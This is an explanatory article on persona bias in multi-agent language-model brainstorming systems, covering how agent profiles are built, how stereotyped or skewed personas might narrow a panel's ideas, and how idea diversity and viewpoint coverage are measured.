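# Persona bias in multi-agent language-model systems: how stereotyped agent profiles affect the range of ideas

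## Personas in groups of language models, and the claim that they filter ideas

Persona bias is a systematic change in what a language-model agent writes, or in how other agents treat its messages, caused by the identity a developer assigned to the agent rather than by the task. Developers of systems that generate ideas often run several agents together and give each one a different identity, or persona, hoping for a wider range of suggestions than a single model would produce. Some researchers fear that the personas instead introduce stereotypes and mainstream opinions that crowd out the views of less represented people. The evidence is mixed, and few experiments have tested the whole process, from assigning personas to losing those views.

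### How a panel of agents works

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces a likely continuation of the text it is given. An agent is a language model that a surrounding program calls repeatedly, with standing instructions, a record of what has happened so far and sometimes tools such as a search engine. In a multi-agent system, several agents, often all running on the same model, exchange messages to produce a shared or pooled result.

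Chat models take two kinds of prompt, as Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bias Runs Deep*. The system prompt sets the context for a whole conversation, and the user prompt gives the task. The persona normally goes into the system prompt. One of the instructions in their experiments names the persona and then adds, "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." The persona is only added text and doesn't change the model itself, so the obvious baseline is an agent without that text, called a default agent.

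Suppose a city wants ideas for improving its buses and sets up five agents with the personas of a night-shift nurse, a 19-year-old student, a wheelchair user, a shop owner and a traffic engineer. In the first round, each agent answers the same question without seeing the others' answers. The program then pastes all five answers into every agent's next prompt, so the student agent's second prompt already contains the engineer agent's proposals. After a few rounds, the program prompts for a single list, which may be all that the city's staff read.

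Published systems vary this pattern. In *LLM Discussion* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), each agent restates its role at the start of every round, receives the other agents' answers from the previous round, and is told in the last round to finalize a list of creative answers. *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming* (Straub, Khan and colleagues, 2025) has two expert personas work in one of three ways: 15 ideas each in isolation, 15 each with the full conversation in view, or five alone followed by ten together. *The Virtual Roundtable* (Dorn, Khan and Mumford, 2026) puts 13 personas in a discussion of AI smart glasses. Each persona may submit two ideas and cast five votes, and a facilitator agent that contributes no ideas watches for groupthink and uneven participation.

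These choices about who sees whose messages, in what order and with what authority make up the communication structure, which can remove ideas even when the personas do not. For instance, Dorn and colleagues' system turns a proposal into a vote for an older one on the board if the two are too similar in meaning. On the bus panel, a late service for hospital staff and one for students might end up as a single entry.

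### How much a profile contains

The most quoted statement of the worry about personas is in a survey of the field, *Creativity in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The survey sorts persona profiles into three levels of detail and illustrates them with an invented technologist called Jack. The last column of the table below applies the same levels to the nurse on the bus panel.

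| Level | What the profile holds | From the survey's sample | For the bus panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Name, gender, age, occupation, affiliation | "a 35-year-old male creative technologist" | You are Ana, a 44-year-old nurse at the city hospital. |
| Medium | Also skills, constraints, knowledge and tools | "proficient in Python, JavaScript, and Unity C#" | You know the hospital's shift times and can look up the bus timetable. |
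| Fine | Also career, publications, habits and personality | "introspective, pattern-seeking" | You have worked nights for twelve years, and you are blunt and impatient with forms. |

Lin and colleagues expect coarse profiles to produce a wider range of ideas, because they constrain the model less, but also some shallow or incoherent contributions. They expect fine profiles to give steadier behavior, but warn that these are laborious to design and risk reinforcing bias. Coarse profiles could easily be more stereotyped than fine ones, however, because a profile that stops at "44-year-old nurse" leaves the model to fill in the rest with whatever tends to accompany those words in its training text.

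### Why designers expect variety

Lu and colleagues observed that models given the same prompt often fail to give diverging answers, even in a lively discussion, a problem they describe as "all LLMs think alike". They used personas to address this, assigning the models roles with different backgrounds and outlooks, such as a visionary millionaire or a futurist.

A little notation makes the reasoning exact. Write p(y | s, q) for the probability that the model produces idea y when its prompt contains persona s and question q. Five default agents all draw from the same distribution, p(y | q), so the extra agents mostly repeat the likeliest ideas. Five personas draw from five distributions, and before any discussion the panel's pool is their average:

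(1/5) × [p(y | s₁, q) + … + p(y | s₅, q)]

If different personas make different ideas more likely, this average spreads over more ideas than the default distribution does. But the same panel can also make an idea rarer in the pool, if every persona makes that idea less likely than it would be with no persona. Once the agents read each other's answers, their prompts also include the shared history, and the five draws are no longer independent.

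Designers also justify personas by comparing them to human teams. Straub and colleagues apply the advice that a brainstorming group should include people from different fields, and hypothesize that the choice of personas shapes the ideas as much as the choice of people does. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) argue that people who write with AI help get similar suggestions if they all use the same model with the same prompt, whereas a set of distinct personas is more like a varied team.

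One weakness of the analogy is that a nurse and a traffic engineer each know things the other doesn't, while five copies of one model share all their knowledge. A persona can only affect which parts of that knowledge the model uses, so different-looking profiles don't guarantee different ideas. Dorn and colleagues compared their 13 character sketches using cosine similarity, which is higher for texts that are closer in meaning. The pairs ranged from 0.54 (a sports fan and a retired empty nester) to 0.83 (a travel enthusiast and a weekend adventurer). These scores are evidence that the sketches differ, but they don't show that the resulting ideas do.

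Designers who tried *FocusGen* (2026), a simulated focus group for visual design, reported cases where the persona seemed to matter. One credited an agent with an engineering background for putting a caffeine molecule on a coffee poster. Another, apparently designing a mascot for a beauty fair, got robot characters only after switching the agents from one gender to the other. The robots were a new idea and quite possibly also a stereotype, so the same change in output could be evidence that personas widen the range of ideas or that they introduce stereotypes. The robot example is one user's remark, however, and chance could explain it.

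### The filter claim and its four steps

In a short passage on fairness, Lin and colleagues warn that personas drawn from narrow or unbalanced data can carry hidden stereotypes and preferences into creative work. They write that this bias "acts like a filter on the idea stream", with skewed agents returning to familiar, mainstream perspectives that crowd out novel ones from less represented backgrounds.

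The claim that personas filter ideas needs separate evidence for each of four steps in a causal chain: the profiles are skewed, skewed profiles lead to stereotyped role-play, stereotyped role-play leads to unequal influence in discussion, and unequal influence narrows the set of ideas.

A researcher has to compare profiles with a reference population to show that they are skewed. Five profiles are too few to represent a city, so the researcher has to test the method that produced them. If the city's staff had a model write 500 rider profiles and almost none described someone who worked nights, while a third of actual riders did, the method would be skewed. A method that made every older rider frail would also be skewed.

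Testing for stereotyped role-play requires a different experiment. The researcher keeps the question fixed, changes only the agent's identity, and compares the answers with a default agent's. A difference alone doesn't show stereotyping, since real groups do differ. Wheelchair users, for example, have good reason to bring up ramps. It would be evidence of stereotyping if a wheelchair-user agent wrote only about ramps when the city's actual wheelchair users also complained about fares and missed connections.

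Personas have unequal influence in the relevant sense if the outcome of the same proposal depends on which persona it is attributed to. To test this, one could attribute an identical plan for a night service to the engineer in half the runs and to the student in the other half, then count how often it reaches the final list in each case. The filter claim also requires that the advantage go to the personas with mainstream views.

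The last step is whether the list the city receives contains fewer kinds of idea, or leaves out perspectives that would otherwise have appeared. The answer depends on what the list is compared with. A comparison with five default agents, using the same model and the same number of ideas and rounds, tests whether the personas did harm. A comparison with a sample of real riders tests whether the panel can stand in for them. A panel could easily pass one test and fail the other.

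None of the steps guarantees the next. Stereotyped role-play could narrow the range of ideas from each persona and still widen the range across the panel, because five caricatures may differ a great deal from one another. A final list can also be narrow when nothing is wrong with the profiles, because the summarizing prompt asked for a short list.

### What the cited works tested

For the sentence about the filter, Lin and colleagues cite Wan and Kalman, who had ten personas write story plots separately. They found that people who then wrote stories with those plots produced a set as varied as people writing without AI. The version in the survey's reference list was titled *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*. Wan and Kalman attribute narrowing to uniform prompts and propose personas as the solution.

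Three more citations support the sentence about crowding out. Gupta and colleagues gave single models reasoning questions under 19 personas and found that accuracy fell for many of the personas. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, had single models write statements for one persona at a time. The models sometimes expressed the stereotypical stance when the profile specified an unusual one. Both results are relevant to stereotyped role-play, but neither experiment involved a group, and the models date from 2023 and are now well behind the frontier.

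The third citation is harder to explain. *Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) describes a story-writing system whose agents have jobs but no demographic identities. Four planning agents decide the central conflict, characters, setting and plot. Five writing agents then write the exposition, rising action, climax, falling action and resolution. A fixed script calls the agents in order, and each reads the earlier agents' output from a shared scratchpad. Raters with a background in writing made 9,900 pairwise judgments. They preferred the versions with writing agents to stories the model wrote in one go, but liked human-written stories best.

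Stereotypes come up in the rating instructions, which ask whether a story avoids them, and in the ethics statement, which warns that models may reinforce them. The experiment's closest measure of the range of ideas is a count of three-word sequences that recur across stories written from different prompts. The untuned system with planning and writing agents scored 43.25 on this repetition measure, compared with 33.35 for the model writing in a single call and 19.24 for people. Length is a likelier explanation for the higher score than a narrower range of ideas, because the multi-agent stories averaged 3,034 words and the single-call stories 1,207. A version with planning agents and one plain finishing agent averaged 926 words and scored 33.49, almost the same as the single call. None of the agents had skewed profiles that could have caused the repetition.

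The survey also lists work on bias in multi-agent settings. Mirza, Huang and colleagues (2025, *MALIBU Benchmark*) had judge agents score nearly identical answers under different identity labels, with creativity as one of four rating scales. Borah and Mihalcea (2024, *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*) had agents with male and female names divide up tasks, and found more stereotyped assignments after discussion than before. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024, *Argumentative Experience*) showed human readers debates among several personas on controversial topics, tracked their eye movements, and compared the debates with a search system that presented two sides. The debates did not draw significantly more attention to opposing views or move readers away from their prior beliefs, but they did offset some of the bias that came from readers' individual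 cognitive tendencies.

None of these seven works compares a skewed panel with a balanced one by counting the ideas each produces. Lin and colleagues criticize studies for often covering only particular kinds of bias, such as gender, or using simplified tasks. They also say that many studies examine the final output and ignore the interaction that led to it. This doesn't apply to Borah and Mihalcea, who recorded assignments before and after the agents talked, but it applies to most of the seven works.

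Later work has started to fill that gap. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) used problem-solving and persuasion tasks to measure how readily agents accept a persona's opinion and how firmly the persona holds to it. Both varied with the persona's identity. Other agents trusted personas of men and White people less, and those personas argued for their opinions less insistently, which fits poorly with the filter claim.

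## What a narrow range of ideas is, and how to measure it

To test whether personas narrow a panel's ideas, a researcher first has to define narrowness. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how ecologists, economists, energy planners and others use the word "diversity" and found that they all refer to the same three properties. Variety is the number of kinds of thing in a set, balance is how evenly the things are spread across those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. None of these is enough alone. For example, Stirling counts a community of twenty beetle species as less diverse than one with fewer species from different insect, reptile and mammal groups, even though the beetle community has more variety.

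He combines the properties in one sum over all pairs of kinds:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of the set that belongs to kind i, and dᵢⱼ is the difference between kinds i and j. Suppose three panels each give the city ten ideas for its buses, and the city's staff rate the difference between each pair of kinds from 0 to 1.

| Ten ideas about | Difference between kinds | D |
|---|---|---|
| Timetables (8), fares (1), vehicles (1) | 1 | 0.17 |
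| Timetables (4), fares (3), vehicles (3) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Earlier first buses (4), later last buses (3), more frequent buses (3) | 0.2 | 0.07 |

These lists would score the same on a simple count of kinds, since each has three. The scores also depend on how the staff define the kinds. If they had treated "timetables" as one kind throughout, the last list would have scored zero. Stirling warns about this sensitivity and thinks it futile to look for a single definitive index. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, adds that differences between pairs don't show whether all the pairs are alike in the same way or each pair in a different way.

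Diversity is a property of a whole set of ideas, whereas quality and originality are properties of single ideas. An idea has quality if it would work and is worth its cost, and it is original if few others would have suggested it. A set of original ideas can still be narrow, for example if they are all about music on buses. Gibberish could easily score well on a diversity measure, so *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) advises using its measure alongside a measure of quality.

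### Varied lists that leave people out

Suppose the city has surveyed its wheelchair users and found three main concerns: broken ramps, fares and missed connections. The panel then proposes to

- run buses past the hospital all night,
- let school classes paint the buses,
- carry parcels on half-empty buses,
- fuel the fleet with gas from food waste,
- hold concerts at the terminus, and
- fit bicycle racks.

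The six ideas are far apart in meaning and would score well on variety, balance and disparity, but none addresses any of the three concerns. A list that proposed daily ramp checks, a repair hotline for ramps, a cap on fares and a rule that buses wait for late connections would be less varied but address all three.

The varied list lacks viewpoint coverage, which is the extent to which the perspectives held in a reference population appear in the output. One could score it as the share of surveyed concerns that come up at least once. The first list scores 0 out of 3, and the second 3 out of 3.

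Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, draw a related distinction between egalitarian diversity, which is highest when every category has an equal share, and representative diversity, which is highest when the shares match those of a reference population. In their example, most people at a Vancouver festival were Sikhs. The crowd had little egalitarian religious diversity, but it could still have represented North American Sikhs well if the main sects attended in proportion to their numbers. Coverage is a weaker requirement than representation, because a concern only has to appear, in any proportion.

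The fear that personas crowd out less represented people is mainly about coverage. Most experiments measure diversity instead, probably because it can be measured from the ideas alone, whereas measuring coverage also requires finding out what real people think.

### Embeddings, average distance and the Vendi score

With thousands of ideas to compare, researchers rarely rate the differences by hand. They use an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v agree in direction:

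cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. The simplest measure of a set's diversity is the mean pairwise cosine distance, which averages 1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of ideas, where vᵢ is the embedding of idea i.

Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score adapts a measure from ecology, the effective number of species. For n ideas, one fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, divides each entry by n and calculates the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of n independent themes. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

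Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

It equals n if the ideas have nothing in common and 1 if they are all identical. Take three ideas for the buses, of which two are the same (a night service) and the third (bicycle racks) is unrelated. The table of similarities is

| | Night service | Night service | Bicycle racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night service | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Night service | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bicycle racks | 0 | 0 | 1 |

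After division by 3, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The duplicates count as one theme with two thirds of the weight. The entropy is (2/3) × 0.405 + (1/3) × 1.099 = 0.637, and its exponential is about 1.89. The set counts as slightly less than two ideas because its two themes have unequal weights.

The mean pairwise distance of the same set is 2/3, which has no such interpretation. Friedman and Dieng point out that average distance also becomes less sensitive as sets grow more varied. In a large set split evenly among unrelated kinds, the average distance is about 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four and 0.88 with eight, while the Vendi score doubles at each step.

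Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether 21 such measures could correctly rank sets of 10,000 items that differed only in variety, only in balance or only in disparity. No measure responded to just one of the three properties. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Their best overall choice was Graph Entropy, which is calculated from a network built over the items, and the Vendi score came second. Results for some measures changed with the embedding model. The only real text in the test was sentences from English Wikipedia, so the ranking may not hold for a panel's list of twenty proposals.

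### Wording that passes for ideas

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, object that embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. They had people and models propose fitness products. Two people gave nearly the same advice about what to eat every day, one recommending plenty of fruit and the other plenty of fruit and vegetables, but they phrased it so differently that the cosine similarity was only 0.37. Two model-written ideas, for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71. If people vary their phrasing more than models do, an embedding measure will exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are than models' ideas.

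Models seem to write in a more uniform style than people. A case study in *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software package for measuring diversity with embeddings, compared essays that people and models had written on the same prompts. With an embedding model trained to detect style, the mean pairwise distance was 0.348 for the people's essays and 0.089 for the models'. With one trained on meaning, the distances were almost identical (0.825 and 0.824), so the models' uniform style did not make their content look less varied. This is some reassurance about using embeddings to measure the range of ideas, although both sets of essays covered the same topics, and the differences between topics may have hidden smaller differences.

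Deng and colleagues use categories instead of embeddings. Each idea gets one category on each of three dimensions: the fitness goal (nine categories), the psychological need (nine) and the form of the product (ten). A language model proposed a first set of categories from the ideas, the researchers revised it to the final 28, and another model assigned the labels. The researchers count how many of the 28 categories a set of ideas uses and how many distinct combinations of three it contains, and they calculate the average number of dimensions on which two ideas differ. For example, a coaching subscription for tracking endurance and a smart device for tracking strength would share a psychological need (progress and mastery) but have different goals and forms. The pair would use five categories and two combinations, and the ideas would differ on two of the three dimensions.

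The categories depend on judgment too. Two different models labeling the same ideas agreed on 76.9% of the labels, and they agreed least on psychological need. The kettlebell and the jump rope are also a less clear case than they seem. Both are smart equipment, and if both count as serving progress and mastery, they differ only in fitness goal, one of the three dimensions, so they are fairly similar by this measure too. Bus ideas would need a new set of categories, and a set based on the panel's own output would omit any concern that no agent raised.

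*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) supports the use of embeddings, because it found that the Vendi score usually agrees with human judges. Five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of sets of research proposals, without knowing which system had written them, and chose the set with more diverse ideas. The Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87% of comparisons, and mean pairwise distance matched it in 81%.

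The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues compared model-written texts with each other, and required every proposal to have the same four parts to reduce the effect of style. Deng and colleagues were mainly worried about comparisons between models and people. Even in their data, embedding measures and categories ranked the experimental conditions in the same order, but the gap between people and a model without personas looked two to three times as large with embeddings as with categories.

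Experiments on personas face this problem even without human participants, because a persona changes the agent's voice. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors, with and without a prompt that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The poet prompt raised the pooled effective rank, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, from 43.7 to 120.2. When a language model instead labeled the core idea of each metaphor, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. The labeling model failed to classify many more of the responses to the poet prompt, so the count may have missed some new ideas. Still, the embedding score nearly tripled while the count of ideas rose only slightly, which is a good reason to report both.

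### Models repeat themselves without personas

Repetition in a panel isn't necessarily caused by persona bias, because models are already repetitive without personas. The best-known evidence is from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They chose 100 of the 26,000 open-ended queries they had collected from chatbot users, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They tested more than 70 models and report on 25 in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most answered that time is a river.

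How repetitive the answers seem depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but those are mostly answers to different questions, and they acknowledge in the revised version of their paper that this isn't a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues took answers from 43 of the original models and paired those that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, though much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

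The effect also appears in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 of them and measured an average similarity of 0.805, and 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a usable set of human answers to the same prompts, so it remains unclear whether the models are more repetitive than people would be.

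Answers to the same question are all highly similar, which also affects how to read a Vendi score. Three different bus ideas with pairwise similarities of 0.7 have eigenvalues of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and score about 1.89, the same as in the worked example, where one idea was a duplicate. With real embeddings, then, the score is useful for comparing sets of answers to the same question from the same embedding model, but a score of 1.89 doesn't mean that the panel had about two ideas.

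### Tracing a narrower list to the personas

"Narrower" is meaningful only with a named comparison. Deng and colleagues, for example, compared 99 sessions without personas to 99 with ordinary people's personas. A test of persona bias also needs a panel with balanced personas, because a comparison with agents without personas can't separate the effect of skewed personas from the effect of having personas at all.

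Suppose the default panel has a Vendi score of 4, a panel with skewed personas scores 6 and a balanced one scores 9. Personas widened the range of ideas, but the city lost part of that benefit because of the skew. If the balanced panel had also scored 6, there would be no evidence that the skew narrowed the range, though the skewed panel could still have worse coverage.

"Balanced" also needs a definition. It can mean that a panel represents groups in proportion to their size or that it represents them equally, a distinction that Steel and colleagues draw. If wheelchair users make up 2% of riders, a five-agent panel chosen in proportion to the ridership will usually include none, while a panel with one seat per group gives them one of the five seats. A researcher who wants to protect coverage would probably choose the second panel, even though it represents the ridership less accurately.

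The panels should all produce the same number of ideas, because a longer list has more room for variety and a Vendi score can't exceed the number of ideas. Other instructions in the prompt can also affect diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues raised embedding diversity with several rewordings that contained no persona, such as a request to avoid clichés. Their poet prompt made a similar request, so we can't attribute its effect to the persona alone.

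Comparing whole panels does not show where ideas were lost, because changing an agent's persona changes both what the agent writes and how the other agents treat it. A label swap keeps the content the same and changes only the persona it is attributed to. For example, the same night-service plan can be attributed to the engineer in some runs and to the student in others. Any difference in the results then comes from how the other agents treat the persona. The reverse test lets the personas write freely but removes their names before the discussion, so that any difference comes from the content.

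It also helps to measure the pool of ideas before the agents talk and again at the end, because this shows whether the agents never produced a missing viewpoint in their roles or dropped it during discussion.

A single score for the whole panel can hide opposite changes in within-persona diversity, which is the spread of ideas that one persona produces, and between-persona diversity, which is the spread across different personas. Deng and colleagues estimate the spread between sessions from each session's first idea alone, which no earlier answer can have influenced. They measure the spread within a session by how quickly new categories appear over ten ideas. In their experiments, personas of ordinary people made the sessions differ more from one another but made each session more repetitive.

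## How imbalance gets into agent profiles

Developers write agent profiles themselves, generate them with a language model, or derive them from records of real people. Skew enters written profiles through the designer's assumptions, generated profiles through the model's tendency to produce the most likely description, and derived profiles through gaps in the records.

### Profiles written by people

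A designer who writes profiles by hand first decides which differences matter. The five agents on the bus panel differ in job, age and disability, but their profiles don't include income, language or access to a smartphone, so the model fills in those details or ignores them. The designer then chooses each profile's traits, probably in combinations that readers will recognize.

The 18 personas in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) range from a fisherman with no formal education to an AI researcher with a doctorate. The researchers wanted broad coverage of the archetypes that often appear in online discourse and public debate, not a statistically representative sample. The set is varied, but because archetypes are familiar combinations of traits, it is less likely to include unusual combinations, such as a fisherman with a doctorate.

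Many researchers don't specify which population their personas should represent, so nobody can check the profiles for skew. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population", while only 22 explicitly discussed representativeness.

Handwritten profiles may still be less stereotyped than generated ones. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten profiles written by experts with ten written by a model, and readers found the model's more stereotyped. But twenty profiles is a small sample, and readers' impressions don't show which groups of people the profiles leave out.

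### Profiles generated by a model

A model writes a profile by repeatedly choosing likely words, and even a mild preference for typical traits can nearly eliminate unusual people from the profiles. Suppose a profile has six unrelated traits, and 80% of real people have the typical version of each. About 10% of people would then be atypical in three or more traits. If the model writes the typical version 95% of the time, that figure falls to 0.2%, a more than fortyfold drop, even though each trait on its own looks only moderately skewed.

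In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) studied the personas that models invent when the prompt contains no demographic information. They gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe a matching person for each, including the person's race, religion, politics and location. Of GPT-4o's personas, 99% were white, 0.05% were Black and 0.12% were conservative. Across the five models, the average persona was about 30 and lived in a large American city, and no persona was Muslim or Jewish.

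However, the models were skewed in different directions. GPT-3.5 made 91% of its personas women, while a small Llama model made all of its personas men. The two Llama models made about 33% and 43% of their personas conservative. About 29% of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary, far more than in any national population, so "mainstream" doesn't fully describe the skew.

Stereotyping can increase the share of minority personas. Amidei and colleagues altered the questionnaires to maximize psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behavior. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links the trait to LGBTQ+ identity. Counting identities alone would make these sets of personas look more inclusive.

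These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The questionnaires came from simulated students, so the personas had no exact population to match. But each of the five models made fewer than 1% of its personas Black, which is hard to explain by the choice of questionnaires.

Developers can avoid some of this imbalance by taking the demographics from a census and having the model write only the rest. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the model-written part matters, using about a million personas produced with six models at four levels of detail. The simplest profiles contained only demographic facts from census data. At higher levels the model added further facts, then attitudes, and finally a free-form life story. The personas voted in simulated US presidential elections and answered 500 questions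 from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys, and the researchers compared their votes and answers with the real results.

The simulated electorate moved left as the model wrote more of the profile. At the extreme, the Democratic candidate won every state, which no candidate has done in a real election with fifty states. One model, Yi-34B, leaned right instead. The votes also depend on how a model plays the role, so they are an indirect measure of the profiles. But the demographics came from the same kind of source however much the model wrote, so the added text is the most likely cause of the shift. The experiment suggests that a longer profile is no safer from bias than a short one if the same model writes it.

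Asking the model for diverse personas helps, but not enough. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, found that a plain request for diversity usually produced clusters of stereotypical responses and missed extreme or unusual combinations of traits. They also gave 100 personas from each of several sources a questionnaire on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, and measured how much of the range of 1,000 real people's answers the personas covered.

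| Source of the personas | Share of the human range covered |
|---|---|
| A name and nothing else | 28.1% |
| Generated life histories | 44.0% |
| Nemotron-Personas, based on US demographic statistics | 51.5% |
| A generator that an AI coding agent rewrote for diversity | 54.1% |
| Other real people, as a check | 91.1% |

A program that Paglieri and colleagues optimized for coverage reached 62.9% coverage. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the role-play, because different profiles can produce the same answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose an identical pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people.

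### Profiles derived from data

Building agent profiles from real records may avoid the problem of invented people. In *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticized earlier systems for their handmade profiles and used publication records to build VirSci, a system for generating research ideas. Each agent is modeled on a published scientist and has that person's affiliations, citation count, research interests and past collaborators, but not their name. A randomly chosen leader invites a team, which discusses a topic, proposes ideas, votes for the most novel one and writes an abstract.

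Scientist i invites scientist j with probability

P(i invites j) = (cᵢⱼ + 1) / Σₖ (cᵢₖ + 1)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times the two have collaborated and the sum runs over everyone in the database. Without the added 1, leaders would only ever invite people they had already worked with. Suppose there are 999 candidates, and the leader has worked with ten of them three times each. Each of the ten is four times as likely to get an invitation as any one stranger, but the 989 strangers together receive 96% of the invitations.

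This opens the team to newcomers among published scientists, but not to people who have never published, because the sum doesn't include them. A VirSci team working on hospital equipment could include an obscure engineer but not a nurse or patient without publications. Lin and colleagues describe PersonaFlow as building research teams from scholarly CVs, so it probably has the same gap.

VirSci's evaluation is unlikely to show who is missing from its agent profiles. Su and colleagues report that teams beat a single agent by an average of 13.8% on alignment with contemporary research and 44.1% on potential impact. Both measures compare the team's abstract with papers that scientists published later, so a nurse's idea that no scientist took up would score poorly on both.

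Social media records include more kinds of people, but developers then filter the data. For *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) started with 47.2 million Reddit submissions, 88.1 million tweets and 681,000 blog posts. On Reddit, they kept only posts of at least 300 characters with a score of two or more and at least two comments. They also removed short tweets and non-English text. They then removed posts that a model rated as low-quality or harmful, with violence counted as harmful. Finally, they excluded anyone with fewer than six remaining posts.

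About 160,000 profiles remained. Together, the rules favor people who write often, at length and in English, though each rule is a sensible way to get detailed, readable profiles. For example, a rider who posted once about being attacked on a night bus could fail several of them.

### Persona Hub and audits of large collections

Persona Hub, a widely used collection, combines web data with model-written descriptions. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, built it in three stages:

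1. They gave a model pages from RedPajama v2, a large collection of web text, and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. A guideline on injections for children, for instance, produced a pediatric nurse.
2. They asked the model who was in a close relationship with each persona, and repeated this for six rounds. The nurse led to a chronically ill child, a colleague and a medical supplier.
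3. They removed personas whose descriptions were nearly identical, which left 1,015,863,523.

Ge and colleagues added the second stage because web text misses people with little online visibility, such as children and beggars. This stage adds them, but as someone else's patient or client. The child's profile is about relying on the nurse for comfort, and a beggar's profile is derived from a shelter worker's. The third stage increases variety but distorts proportions, since one profile may replace thousands of similar ones. A random sample from Persona Hub therefore doesn't represent any population. The 370 million profiles the team released in 2025 all describe people with exceptional expertise.

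Few people have audited who appears in Persona Hub, partly because most of its descriptions don't specify demographics. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) searched a million of them and found 1,591 that clearly indicated both sex and one of four occupations. In these, the share of women was about a fifth below the US figure among teachers and about one and a half times the US figure among software developers. This evidence is weak because only 0.16% of the descriptions were usable.

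Bae's main audit covers Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of a million adult profiles that NVIDIA released in April 2026. Age, sex and province each closely matched official statistics, but some combinations of traits did not. Women made up 29% of machine operators in the profiles and 10% in the official figures. About 1% of the profiled men aged 19 to 25 were on active military duty, whereas conscription implies a real share of 26% to 29% for ages 19 to 22.

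According to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently. Treating traits as independent can produce profiles of people who don't exist. If a fifth of a city's riders are over 70 and a fifth work nights, combining the two traits at random makes 4% of the profiles night workers over 70, even if the city has none. Bae can't rule out that NVIDIA balanced the occupations deliberately. Either way, a panel drawn from this collection would include more women in male-dominated jobs than a real sample, which would make it less stereotyped, but it would have hardly any conscripts, which would worsen its coverage.

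*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) shows for the same Korean profiles that the size of a measured skew also depends on the statistics used for comparison. Populations keep changing after a fixed collection of profiles is released. In NVIDIA's Indian profiles, Bae found large deviations in four occupational groups when using a recent labor survey, and in seven when using the 2011 census.

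Hu and colleagues audited personality instead of demographics. They had a model answer a Big Five questionnaire as 5,000 personas from each of six public collections, and compared the answers with those of a million people. None of the collections matched the human distribution. By one measure, Persona Hub's distance from it was 0.298, compared with 0.369 for the model without personas and 0.247 for personas that GPT-4o had invented. Basing profiles on web pages, as Persona Hub does, evidently doesn't make their personalities more realistic than inventing them.

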